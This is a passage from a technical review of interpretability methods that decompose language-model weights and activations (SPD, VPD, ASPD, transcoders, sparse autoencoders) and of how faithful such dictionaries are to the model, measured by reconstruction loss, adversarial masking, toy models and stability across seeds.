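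SPD's importance function was too limited for transformers. It gave each subcomponent its own tiny network, whose only input was the dot product of v with the current activation. Christensen and Smith point out that a function confined to one position can't distinguish the two uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" if both have the same representation, although the second matters more for what follows. They added a small attention network so that the predicted importance could depend on other tokens. When they decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, they also found that the decomposition could add its own computations to the unused subcomponents. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at each training step.

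### VPD step by step

Stochastic masks test the typical combination, and the worst one can be far worse. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model's decomposition on stochastic masks alone, they could find permitted masks that made its predictions worse than random. Their remedy, published in May 2026, is adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD (APD was taken). It keeps SPD's subcomponents and adds an optimizer that searches for damaging masks during training. It also writes each matrix as

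W_l = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ_l

where Δ_l is whatever the subcomponents have not yet captured. The sum is thus exact throughout training. Δ_l can have a high rank, so it could hide a complicated computation, and VPD prevents this by fixing its causal importance at 0 and masking it like any other unneeded part.

Training begins with 400 steps that only fit the sum of the subcomponents to the weights. Each of the 400,000 main steps then goes as follows:

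1. Run the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens. Save its predictions and the vectors that enter its 24 matrices.
2. Feed these vectors to the causal importance network, which returns a g for every subcomponent at every token position.
3. Build one set of stochastic masks and one set of adversarial masks from g.
4. Replace the matrices with masked versions, Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ_l, and run the same passages again. Since the masks differ from token to token, so do the matrices.
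5. Compare the new predictions with the saved ones, and adjust u, v and the importance network to lower the total loss.

The causal importance network is an eight-layer transformer. At each position it receives 27,648 numbers, the inputs to all 24 matrices. It can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which is useful because a key or value at one position matters only if some later position attends to it. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. A network of that size could easily perform the model's computation itself, so the validity of the dictionary depends heavily on the masks. In a typical step, VPD masks a random subset of the 24 matrices at each position, from one to all of them, which tests a wider range of combinations.

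An adversarial mask uses the same formula, m = g + (1 − g) r, but an optimizer chooses r to make the predictions as bad as possible. It follows the gradient to increase the KL divergence, and sets any value of r below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The optimizer can't change the mask of a subcomponent with g = 1, because m is then 1 for every r.

An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose that 1,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, about half of them up and half down at random. Together they shift it by only about 0.3. An adversary that can select subcomponents by sign could keep the 500 that push upwards and remove the others, for a shift of 5. That shift would come from noise in one text, not from a flaw in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch flaws that damage many texts at once. In training, they carry the same values of r over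 from batch to batch and update them three times per step, so that the values are repeatedly tested on new texts. For evaluation, they start with new values, shared by all passages in a batch, and allow more updates. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and longer attacks still defeat their decomposition.

### The five loss terms

Let P be the original model's prediction and Q_r the prediction under the masks that r produces. The first two terms measure how far apart these are, averaged over the batch:

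L_stochastic = average of D(P ‖ Q_r) over random r

L_adversarial = maximum of D(P ‖ Q_r) over r, as far as the optimizer can find it

Both terms train for mechanistic faithfulness. The stochastic term also keeps training from stalling at the start and from focusing too much on the worst ablations and too little on ordinary ones.

The next two terms depend on how often each subcomponent is important. For a batch of B passages of T tokens, let S_c be the sum of g_c^p over all BT token positions. If g were always 0 or 1, S_c would be the number of positions that need subcomponent c. The terms are

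L_importance = (1/BT) Σ_c S_c

L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_c S_c log₂(1 + S_c)

The first makes as few subcomponents as possible important on each token, and the second favours simple ones. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4. At p = 2, a g of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, which makes the early stages easier to optimize. At p = 0.4 it adds 0.40, so the penalty is closer to a count of nonzero values and discourages small leftover ones.

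The last term shrinks the leftover matrices:

L_Δ = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_ij (Δ_l,ij)²

where N is the number of decomposed weights. The full loss is

L_VPD = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ

The last coefficient is so large because individual weights are small. At the end of training, the root-mean-square difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights was still about 0.0015.

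VPD thus has no k to choose, but its other settings still require judgement. Bushnaq and colleagues call the importance coefficient one of the most sensitive settings. Setting it too high makes the decomposition collapse and predict badly, while setting it too low makes too many subcomponents important at once. The number of subcomponents matters less. The researchers supplied more than they expected to need, and only about 10,000 of the 38,912 remained in use.

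### When a rank-one part is not simple

A rank-one matrix sounds as simple as a part could be. But two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a matrix of rank one if they share a direction:

u aᵀ + u bᵀ = u (a + b)ᵀ

One subcomponent can contain two mechanisms, one that reads direction a and another that reads direction b, if both write along direction u. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when its input had a strongly positive dot product with v and something unrelated when the dot product was strongly negative.

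The importance term doesn't favor splitting such a pair. If the two mechanisms are needed on 100 different tokens each, the penalty is 200 whether they are merged or separate. If both are sometimes needed on the same token, merging them gives a lower penalty. The frequency term does favor splitting them, because it grows faster than the number of tokens. It is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the merged part and 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,330, for the two separate parts.

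The problem is more serious in a theoretical construction that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits in each group of eight share the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. Each group therefore adds up to a single rank-one matrix, so eight parts would satisfy the importance term even though the network has 64 circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the number of digits needed to describe a subcomponent. An error in a frequently used subcomponent damages more predictions, so a description has to give its numbers more precisely, and the extra digits grow with the logarithm of how often it is used. The dictionary depends on this formula as well as on the model, but they chose the formula largely by experiment and say that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

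### From subcomponents to components

Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices or needs a higher rank will be split across several subcomponents. In Braun and colleagues' method, a single component could represent the whole mechanism. VPD recovers larger components afterwards by grouping subcomponents that the model needs on the same tokens.

The method first rounds each g to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.01, and counts a group as important wherever any of its members is. For k groups, it then looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

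C = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is important and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. The term log₂ k is the number of bits it takes to name one of k groups, and α sets the cost of describing the matrices inside a group. Larger groups mean fewer names, but they bring in members that a given token may not need.

At the start, every subcomponent is its own group. The algorithm merges pairs one after another, with a strong preference for the cheapest merges and some randomness to avoid dead ends. It continues until a single group is left, then returns to the point at which further merging stopped lowering the cost. For two equally common subcomponents in a large dictionary, a merge pays if

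α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where q is the share of one's important tokens on which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, they merge if q is above about 0.6. The two halves of an identity matrix that the model always uses have a q of 1, so they merge at any α, and it no longer matters at which angle training happened to split them.

The grouping compares subcomponents only at the same token position, so it will miss the connection when an attention mechanism uses a query subcomponent at one position and a key subcomponent at an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues tuned α only lightly and seldom used the groups, because they found most single subcomponents understandable. Training also doesn't match the grouping, because the adversary can remove one half of a group and keep the other. This is a stricter test than removing whole components, and it may make some descriptions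 longer than necessary.

### Using a sparse code to gate the weights

VPD learns from activations only indirectly, through the importance network. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) give activations a larger role in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They agree that the weights alone don't determine the split. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), is meant to determine it by tying each weight component to one feature of the model's activations.

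The ideal approach would be to remove each feature and measure the effect on every component that reads it, remove each component and measure the effect on every feature it writes, and train for a decomposition in which few of these links are strong. With 24,576 components and as many features, this would mean testing about 600 million pairs at every training step. ASPD instead builds the link into the architecture by using a single sparse code for both features and components.

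ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual-stream vector r, so the latents have to describe what the model represents. The same code also controls the weight components. If latent c is active, its gate g_c is 1 and the component u_c v_cᵀ is switched on; otherwise g_c is 0. For an input x, the components together produce

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

and training lowers

L_ASPD = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²

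where y = Wx is the matrix's true output, r̂ is the rebuilt residual-stream vector and λ sets the balance between the two errors. A BatchTopK rule limits the code to 32 active latents on average. The latent decides only whether its component is on, and the component's own reading direction v_c decides how strongly it acts.

For most matrices, r is the residual stream before the matrix. For an attention layer's output matrix, whose input already combines information from several positions, Cao and colleagues use the residual stream after the attention layer, so that the latents describe what the components write to it. They applied ASPD to single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, and to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components in total.

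### Training on one matrix or on the final output

Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's difficulties in larger models to its training target. VPD's components are learned from changes in the final prediction, so the learning signal must pass back through every later layer. ASPD measures the components' error against the output of the matrix itself, so depth matters much less. Adding this local error to VPD's loss raised its interpretability scores somewhat in all three models they tested, but did not reliably improve their other measures.

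Cao and colleagues' own comparison of the two methods is harder to judge because they used the same basic sparsity coefficient for VPD in all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues advise retuning it for each model. Cao and colleagues report that a version of VPD that adjusts the coefficient automatically did not change their conclusions, but other settings, such as the two learning rates, may also need tuning.

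The argument for training on the final output is that a model does not use everything its matrices write. Later layers often suppress responses that arise only because directions overlap, but training on a local target makes the components reproduce them.

The small network compresses its three inputs into two numbers, then recovers them with a second matrix, whose rows are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and a cut-off at zero. If only the first input is present, the second matrix receives d₁ and outputs (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the cut-off turns into the correct (1, 0, 0). If this matrix is split into one part per row, the first part outputs (1, 0, 0), and each of the other two adds −0.5 in its own position, which the cut-off removes. The first part is therefore enough to produce the correct final output, and the others can be included fully, partly or not at all without changing it. The three parts also add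 up to the matrix.

Measured against the matrix's own output, the first part has a squared error of 0.5. Local training with one active part would learn a different dictionary, in which each part writes the matrix's full output for its input. The first part, for example, would write (1, −0.5, −0.5). The local error would then be zero, but the parts would write negative values that the network discards, and they would sum to 1.5 times the matrix. ASPD's loss does not rule this out. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirements that the parts sum to the weights and survive ablation in any combination, because adding them to VPD had mixed effects and adding them to a transcoder mostly made it worse.

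Different internal computations can lead to the same prediction, so training on the final output can miss differences inside the model. Braun and colleagues sometimes matched hidden activations as well for this reason. VPD's subcomponents can be parts of the matrix even when the masked model computes some intermediate values differently, whereas ASPD's components can reproduce a matrix's output without being parts of it.

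The same disagreement lies behind a broader claim by Cao and colleagues, that a transcoder is a special case of weight decomposition. The algebra is simple. Without its bias, a transcoder latent that reads w and writes d contributes

ReLU(w · x) d = g (w · x) d, where g is 1 if w · x > 0 and 0 otherwise

This is a rank-one component with v = w and u = d, and its gate depends on the same reading direction, w. Setting λ to zero in ASPD's loss and using w for both the gate and v therefore gives a transcoder. ASPD is more general because it learns the gate and the reading direction separately.

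Cao and colleagues apply this version to one weight matrix at a time. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer, so its latents cannot be parts of any single matrix. Even for one matrix, the latents need not add up to the weights. Braun and colleagues had required their components to sum to the model. They also judge whether a component is active by its effect on the output, while a transcoder latent is active whenever its input passes a threshold. By Braun and colleagues' definition, Cao and colleagues' transcoder and ASPD both approximate what a matrix does to typical inputs but do not decompose the matrix.

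## How closely an extracted dictionary reproduces the model

Researchers can test a dictionary before they know what its parts do. They run the model with some of the parts in place of the original matrices or activations, and measure how much its predictions change. The result depends on which parts they keep, how they measure the change and what they trained the dictionary to do. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the VPD decomposition of the 67-million-weight model under many different masks, and their results show all three effects.

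### How many parts are in use

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, 9,728 for each layer. After training, 9,972 remained alive, with an average causal importance above one millionth. Each token needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%. That is eight or nine per matrix, whereas each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Needed per token |
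|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

A subcomponent counts as "needed" here if the importance network predicts that its causal importance is above zero. The loss figures show whether those 205 subcomponents are enough.

### The loss with different parts kept

All rows but the first leave out Δ, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents did not capture.

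| What the model runs on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

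The loss of 2.72 shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original matrices, and any exact split of the weights would do at least as well. The claim that 205 subcomponents per token are enough depends on the lower rows. Keeping only those 205 raises the loss by 0.23, and restoring the supposedly unneeded subcomponents removes nearly all of that increase, so together they do contribute something. Stochastic masks give a lower loss because they keep, on average, half of every subcomponent with an importance of zero.

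Discarding the subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, so these matter very little. Scaling each subcomponent by its importance raises the loss more, since it weakens all of them as far as the masks allow. The 0.5 threshold exceeds that limit by completely removing subcomponents that the importance network scored as partly needed.

### What a small rise in loss can hide

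A loss of 3.02 is about what a model would get by dividing its probability equally among 20 tokens, compared with 15 for the original model. The damage looks much larger in the last column of the table, which gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. Gao and colleagues proposed this measure because raw losses are hard to interpret.

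The small model trained for 100,000 steps. It predicts as well with all its subcomponents as the original did after about 82,400 steps, but if only the subcomponents above 0.5 are used, it predicts no better than the original did after about 8,000 steps.

The two scales differ so much because the loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. Guessing equally among all 50,277 tokens would give a loss of ln 50,277, or 10.83. The first 8% of training brought the loss down from around that level to 3.02. The other 92% lowered it by only 0.31, including about 0.01 in the last 18% of training. Much of what a model learns late may affect only a few tokens, so removing it hardly changes the average loss.

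A more common measure is "loss recovered". *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the original model's loss, H* the loss with the reconstructed activations and H₀ the loss with those activations set to zero. Setting activations to zero can do enormous damage, which makes this a lenient scale. If it reduced the small model to guessing equally among all tokens, a loss of 3.02 would count as 96% recovered. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents scored 98.2% on this measure. Yet with the dictionary in place, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

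Bushnaq and colleagues compare that 10% with their own 8% to 27%, and point out that they decomposed a whole model while Gao and colleagues replaced activations at a single layer. But the 27% is for stochastic masks, which keep a large part of every subcomponent. An autoencoder uses only its few active latents, so the 8% to 12% for needed subcomponents is the closer comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the comparison assumes both models used training compute about equally efficiently.

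### Searching for harmful combinations

The masks in the table are either random or fixed by a simple rule. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD's adversarial optimizer on 128 passages of 512 tokens each to search for the most damaging permitted masks.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, the KL divergence from the model's prediction P to a uniform guess over all 50,277 tokens is ln 50,277 minus the entropy of P. This averages about 8 if the model's average entropy is close to its loss. A divergence of 25 or 40 is therefore far worse than guessing uniformly. The altered model must be giving almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

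All this damage comes from removing parts that the importance network had rated as wholly or partly unneeded. That rating is therefore fairly reliable when parts are removed in random combinations, but much less reliable when someone has searched for a damaging combination. Even so, the text that the model generated under the 20-step masks was not complete nonsense. A decomposition made without adversarial training had a higher loss, especially when the masks removed nearly all of the unneeded parts. Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, but they think much more is possible.

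### Counting parts in different dictionaries

Keeping more parts active almost always gives a better reconstruction, so researchers compare two methods by varying the number of active parts and checking which method has the lower loss at each level of sparsity. The comparison is simple between two autoencoders but harder between VPD and transcoders, whose parts differ in size and reach.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same small model, with about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and between 8 and 64 of them active. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in loss, counting active parts in three ways:

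- **Per module.** For VPD a module is one weight matrix, and for a transcoder it is the encoder at one layer.
- **Per MLP output.** This count allows for VPD's use of two matrices in each MLP, and for cross-layer latents that write to several layers.
- **By total size.** This is the number of weights in all the active parts.

The last count matters because a VPD subcomponent in an MLP is fairly large. It has one direction with 768 entries and one with 3,072, for 3,840 numbers in total. A per-layer latent has 1,536, half for reading and half for writing. A cross-layer latent that reads at the first layer and writes to all four also has 3,840.

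VPD had a smaller rise in loss than the transcoders at equal sparsity under all three counts. But the test favoured VPD, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, because they had trained it on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures, and had trained the transcoders on the output of each MLP.

### The same comparison with matched training

They then trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final prediction, as for VPD. Each transcoder can take its input from the altered residual stream, which contains the errors of the transcoders before it, or from the clean stream of the original model. Alternatively, researchers can replace only one MLP at a time. A transcoder that really imitated its MLP would do about equally well in all three settings.

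| Dictionary | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, trained on the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer, trained on the clean stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer, trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears here. With 16 active latents, transcoders trained and tested on the clean stream raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. (VPD's figures are higher than the 0.23 for the whole model above, so they are best compared only within this experiment.)

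The right-hand column, however, shows that the transcoders achieved their low losses by learning to compensate for one another's errors, so they failed when those errors changed. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem. A low loss in one setting was therefore poor evidence of how the transcoders would perform in another. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD's loss is somewhat higher because it stays closer to the model's own computation. Part of VPD's stability surely comes from training on many different masks, and a transcoder trained on a mixture of settings might become more stable too.

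### Figures for larger models

For larger models, most published figures are for dictionaries of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the rise in loss when autoencoder reconstructions replace the activations of nine models. The four largest are:

| Model | Original loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 |
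| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 |

Most of these rises are well below VPD's 0.23, but VPD masks every attention and MLP matrix, while an autoencoder replaces only one set of activations. A single direction can account for much of the error. Handling the direction of greatest variation separately and restoring it afterwards reduced the rise for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.065, but hardly changed it for Gemma-2-9B.

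Other studies report how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations themselves. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than predicting the average. The cross-layer transcoders in *CLT-Forge* explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, an FVU of about 0.2 to 0.3.

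A low FVU does not guarantee a small effect on predictions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their autoencoders had about the same FVU on the residual stream as on attention and MLP outputs, but those on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more. One likely reason is that the stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so errors there can affect more of the later computation.

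Shabalin and Piotrowski found a sharper contrast between the two measures. They kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each MLP and trained one extra matrix per layer to correct the output. In Gemma 3 4B, the corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a much higher FVU. More elaborate corrections lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. But as in the first VPD comparison, the training objectives differed, because they trained their corrections partly on KL divergence.

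### Necessary but not sufficient

If a dictionary contains the model's mechanisms, keeping only the right ones for an input should leave the output nearly the same. A large change means the dictionary has missed something important or some of its parts are spurious. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. *SAEBench* likewise treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a necessary but not sufficient test of autoencoders, because small gains in it often bring no improvement on other tests.

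Reproducing the model's output is not enough to show that a dictionary captures the model's computation, because a different computation, even a lookup table of the training texts, can produce the same output. A high score is especially weak evidence if researchers trained for it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could easily get almost perfect reconstruction from the needed subcomponents alone by adding that score to VPD's training loss. They left the score out because a dictionary can improve it without capturing any more of the model's computation. The losses of 2.94 to 3.02 are informative partly because training did not target them.

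*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers study a single text with a cross-layer transcoder. They hold the original model's attention proportions fixed and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The result can then match the original exactly on that text, however poor the transcoder is, so the transcoder's quality can be judged from the size of the corrections but not from the match.

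Two dictionaries with different parts can also reproduce a model about equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B autoencoders trained on different amounts of data. One trained on 5 million tokens recovered 98.4% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 98.9%, with nearly the same number of active latents. According to the paper, similar performance does not guarantee that the same latents will reappear.

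## Whether the dictionary matches the model's real mechanisms

Two dictionaries with different parts can reproduce a model about equally well, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them. They can decompose small models whose mechanisms they already know and compare the parts with those mechanisms. They can also repeat a decomposition with a different dictionary size, random starting point or training text. If the parts change, the result depends on something besides the model.

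### Toy models with a known answer

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on a toy model of superposition:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

This is a larger version of the compressing network described earlier, with 5 inputs compressed into 2 numbers, or 40 into 10. The correct decomposition again has one rank-one part per column of W. For each column, the researchers found the part that pointed in the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine of the angle between the two and the ratio of their lengths across all columns. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both. Bushnaq and colleagues later ran the same test on SPD and added versions with an identity matrix in the middle.

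| Model | Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, with identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, with identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its parts were about 7% to 11% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to APD's penalty on singular values, which favors small parts even though the parts must add up to the full weights. SPD penalizes a subcomponent's importance, not its size. In one run, the researchers gave SPD 20 subcomponents for five columns, and the 15 extra ones shrank to almost nothing. APD also failed on the models with an identity matrix.

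A harder test uses a model with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons. The model has to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. It has too few neurons to give each function its own, so it spreads each function over several. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons that the model used for that function. Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at a time. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, and changed a lot if they removed them. But some components also carried part of a second function, and removing one of these damaged the output whenever the second input was present. This mixing was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

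The two methods gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD split it into about 100 parts, one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the model needs together on almost every input, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD was wrong because k, the number of active components, was badly chosen. They may well be right, since SPD's parts match the model's neurons more closely and don't mix functions. But they say they were unsure of the right answer beforehand, so for this matrix they took the answer from SPD, the method being tested. The test is more independent for the columns of W, or for a network that Braun and colleagues coded by hand.

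SPD, like VPD, is sensitive to the coefficient of the importance penalty. When the coefficient was too high, SPD found about 100 subcomponents in the output matrix instead of 50, and many importance values fell well below 1. The reconstruction loss also rose, which gives researchers some warning. SPD succeeded on a three-layer version with 102 functions, where APD had struggled, but its results on the two- and three-layer models varied with the random seed.

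### A two-step task for a small transformer

Christensen and Smith tested SPD on a transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, and no MLPs. Each input is a random sequence of tokens in which a special token, s, appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first s. In "4 s 7 2 9 s", for example, the answer is 7.

An attention head can't attend to later positions, so the model needs two steps. In the first layer, the position of the 7 attends to the s before it and records that it follows an s. In the second layer, the final s attends to the position with that record and copies its token. SPD recovered this circuit with one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. The second value matrix had 11, about five of which were active on the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith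 think this matrix needs more than one because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens and a single direction can't carry enough information.

The decomposed model gave almost the same answers as the original, but its attention differed, mostly in the first layer, where the KL divergence between the two models' attention proportions was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. Part of this gap may be harmless, because most positions have no influence on the answer and nothing pushed the decomposition to reproduce the attention they receive. Still, producing the same output did not guarantee that the decomposed model reached it by the same steps. Christensen and Smith add that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in a toy transformer, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

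### Latents that match a concept but have no effect

Tests of sparse autoencoders often use a weaker kind of known answer, in which researchers know the rules behind the text but not how the model applies them. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. The models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the output of each model's first layer.

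In the arithmetic language, an operator comes before the expressions it applies to, so a model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. One latent was active exactly when one expression was missing. If the model used this latent to count, forcing its value up or down should have changed how many expressions the model wrote. Menon and colleagues set it to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value. The model still wrote four expressions every time a text needed four more, and eight when it needed eight. Forcing a latent for adjectives in the English fragment had no visible effect either.

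This shows that the latent didn't control the count, even though its activations matched the count so well. The model may still use the count, because other latents might carry it. The autoencoders were also very sensitive to how the researchers normalized the vectors. For the arithmetic language, the share of valid strings with TopK reconstructions in place ranged from 99.88% to zero depending on the normalization. Adding a training term that rewarded causal effects often produced latents that influenced the output, but the researchers call this a proof of concept.

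Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a task for which earlier research had traced the mechanism inside a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three facts matter: the name to predict, the repeated name and which of them comes first. The researchers built a reference dictionary from these facts. For example, its direction for "Mary" as the answer is

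u_Mary = (average activation when the answer is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

To change the answer from Mary to John, they subtract u_Mary from the activation and add u_John. They compare autoencoders with this reference on three criteria. The model should be able to do the task using only the autoencoder's reconstruction. It should fail when given only the reconstruction error. Swapping one or two latents should change one fact without affecting the others.

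Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did poorly on all three tests, although many of their latents closely matched a particular name or position. Standard autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts passed the first two tests but were poor at swapping facts. Two newer designs, TopK and gated autoencoders, came close to the reference dictionary even at swapping facts when trained on the same prompts. They did better when the researchers could swap whichever latents fitted the change than when the researchers had to choose latents by their labels. Autoencoders can find directions that the model uses, but a good label is not enough to show that a latent is one of them.

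### When a broad latent splits

Without a known answer, researchers can still check whether a dictionary's parts survive a change in its size. In activation dictionaries they often don't, because broad latents split into narrower ones. Suppose a model represents any text about a pet with the direction p, and adds d for dogs or c for cats. A text about dogs then gives p + d and a text about cats gives p + c. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what a dictionary does with this family:

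- **One latent.** It learns p with a little of d and c mixed in, and is active on all pets.
- **Two latents.** They learn p + d and p + c. Only one is active on each text, but no latent is active on all pets.
- **Three latents.** They can learn p, d and c separately, with two active on each text.

Someone who studied only the dictionary with two latents might conclude that the model has no general concept of a pet. Braun and colleagues point out that splitting also makes circuits harder to follow, because each extra latent adds connections.

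Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD avoids feature splitting. They decomposed their small language model with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive in every run, and sparsity and reconstruction remained about the same. By contrast, nearly all the latents stayed alive in transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The researchers concluded from a geometric comparison that the larger transcoders were splitting old latents rather than finding new ones.

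In this experiment, a subcomponent is alive if it activates at least once per million tokens. The earlier count of 9,972 included every subcomponent with an average causal importance above one millionth, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Because importance never exceeds 1, every subcomponent in the earlier count must have had nonzero importance on more than one token per million. The lower figures in this experiment therefore suggest a stricter threshold for "activates" or a difference between the training runs.

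The flat count of retained subcomponents is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't produce extra parts. It is weaker evidence that the parts are the right ones, because two runs could each retain 7,000 subcomponents and have few in common. The count may also depend on the importance penalty, as it did in the toy models.

### Different seeds, different latents

The random seed sets an autoencoder's initial weights. It has nothing to do with the model under study, so ideally it wouldn't affect the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and found that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. They saw similar disagreement in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than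 ReLU ones trained with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Latents that don't reappear when another autoencoder is trained seem to matter less than those that do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent how likely a similar one was to appear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Most unstable latents responded to rare surface features of the text and had little effect individually.

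Unstable latents can still reflect real structure in the model. Suppose a model uses a whole plane of directions. One autoencoder might describe the plane with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The best match between their latents has a cosine of only 0.71, but both have found the same plane. In a synthetic model with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that autoencoders can recover such a space every time without agreeing on the latents inside it. Comparing latents one by one therefore exaggerates the disagreement, although researchers who label single latents would still get different labels from different seeds.

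*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the problem as one of identifiability. If the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, researchers want training to recover those directions, apart from their order and scale. This is possible if the directions are close enough to perpendicular, but if they overlap heavily, several sparse combinations can give the same vector. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the language model around a fixed dictionary until its activations have only one sparse description. But this changes the model to fit the dictionary, so it doesn't settle which features the original model had.

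### The case for atomic features

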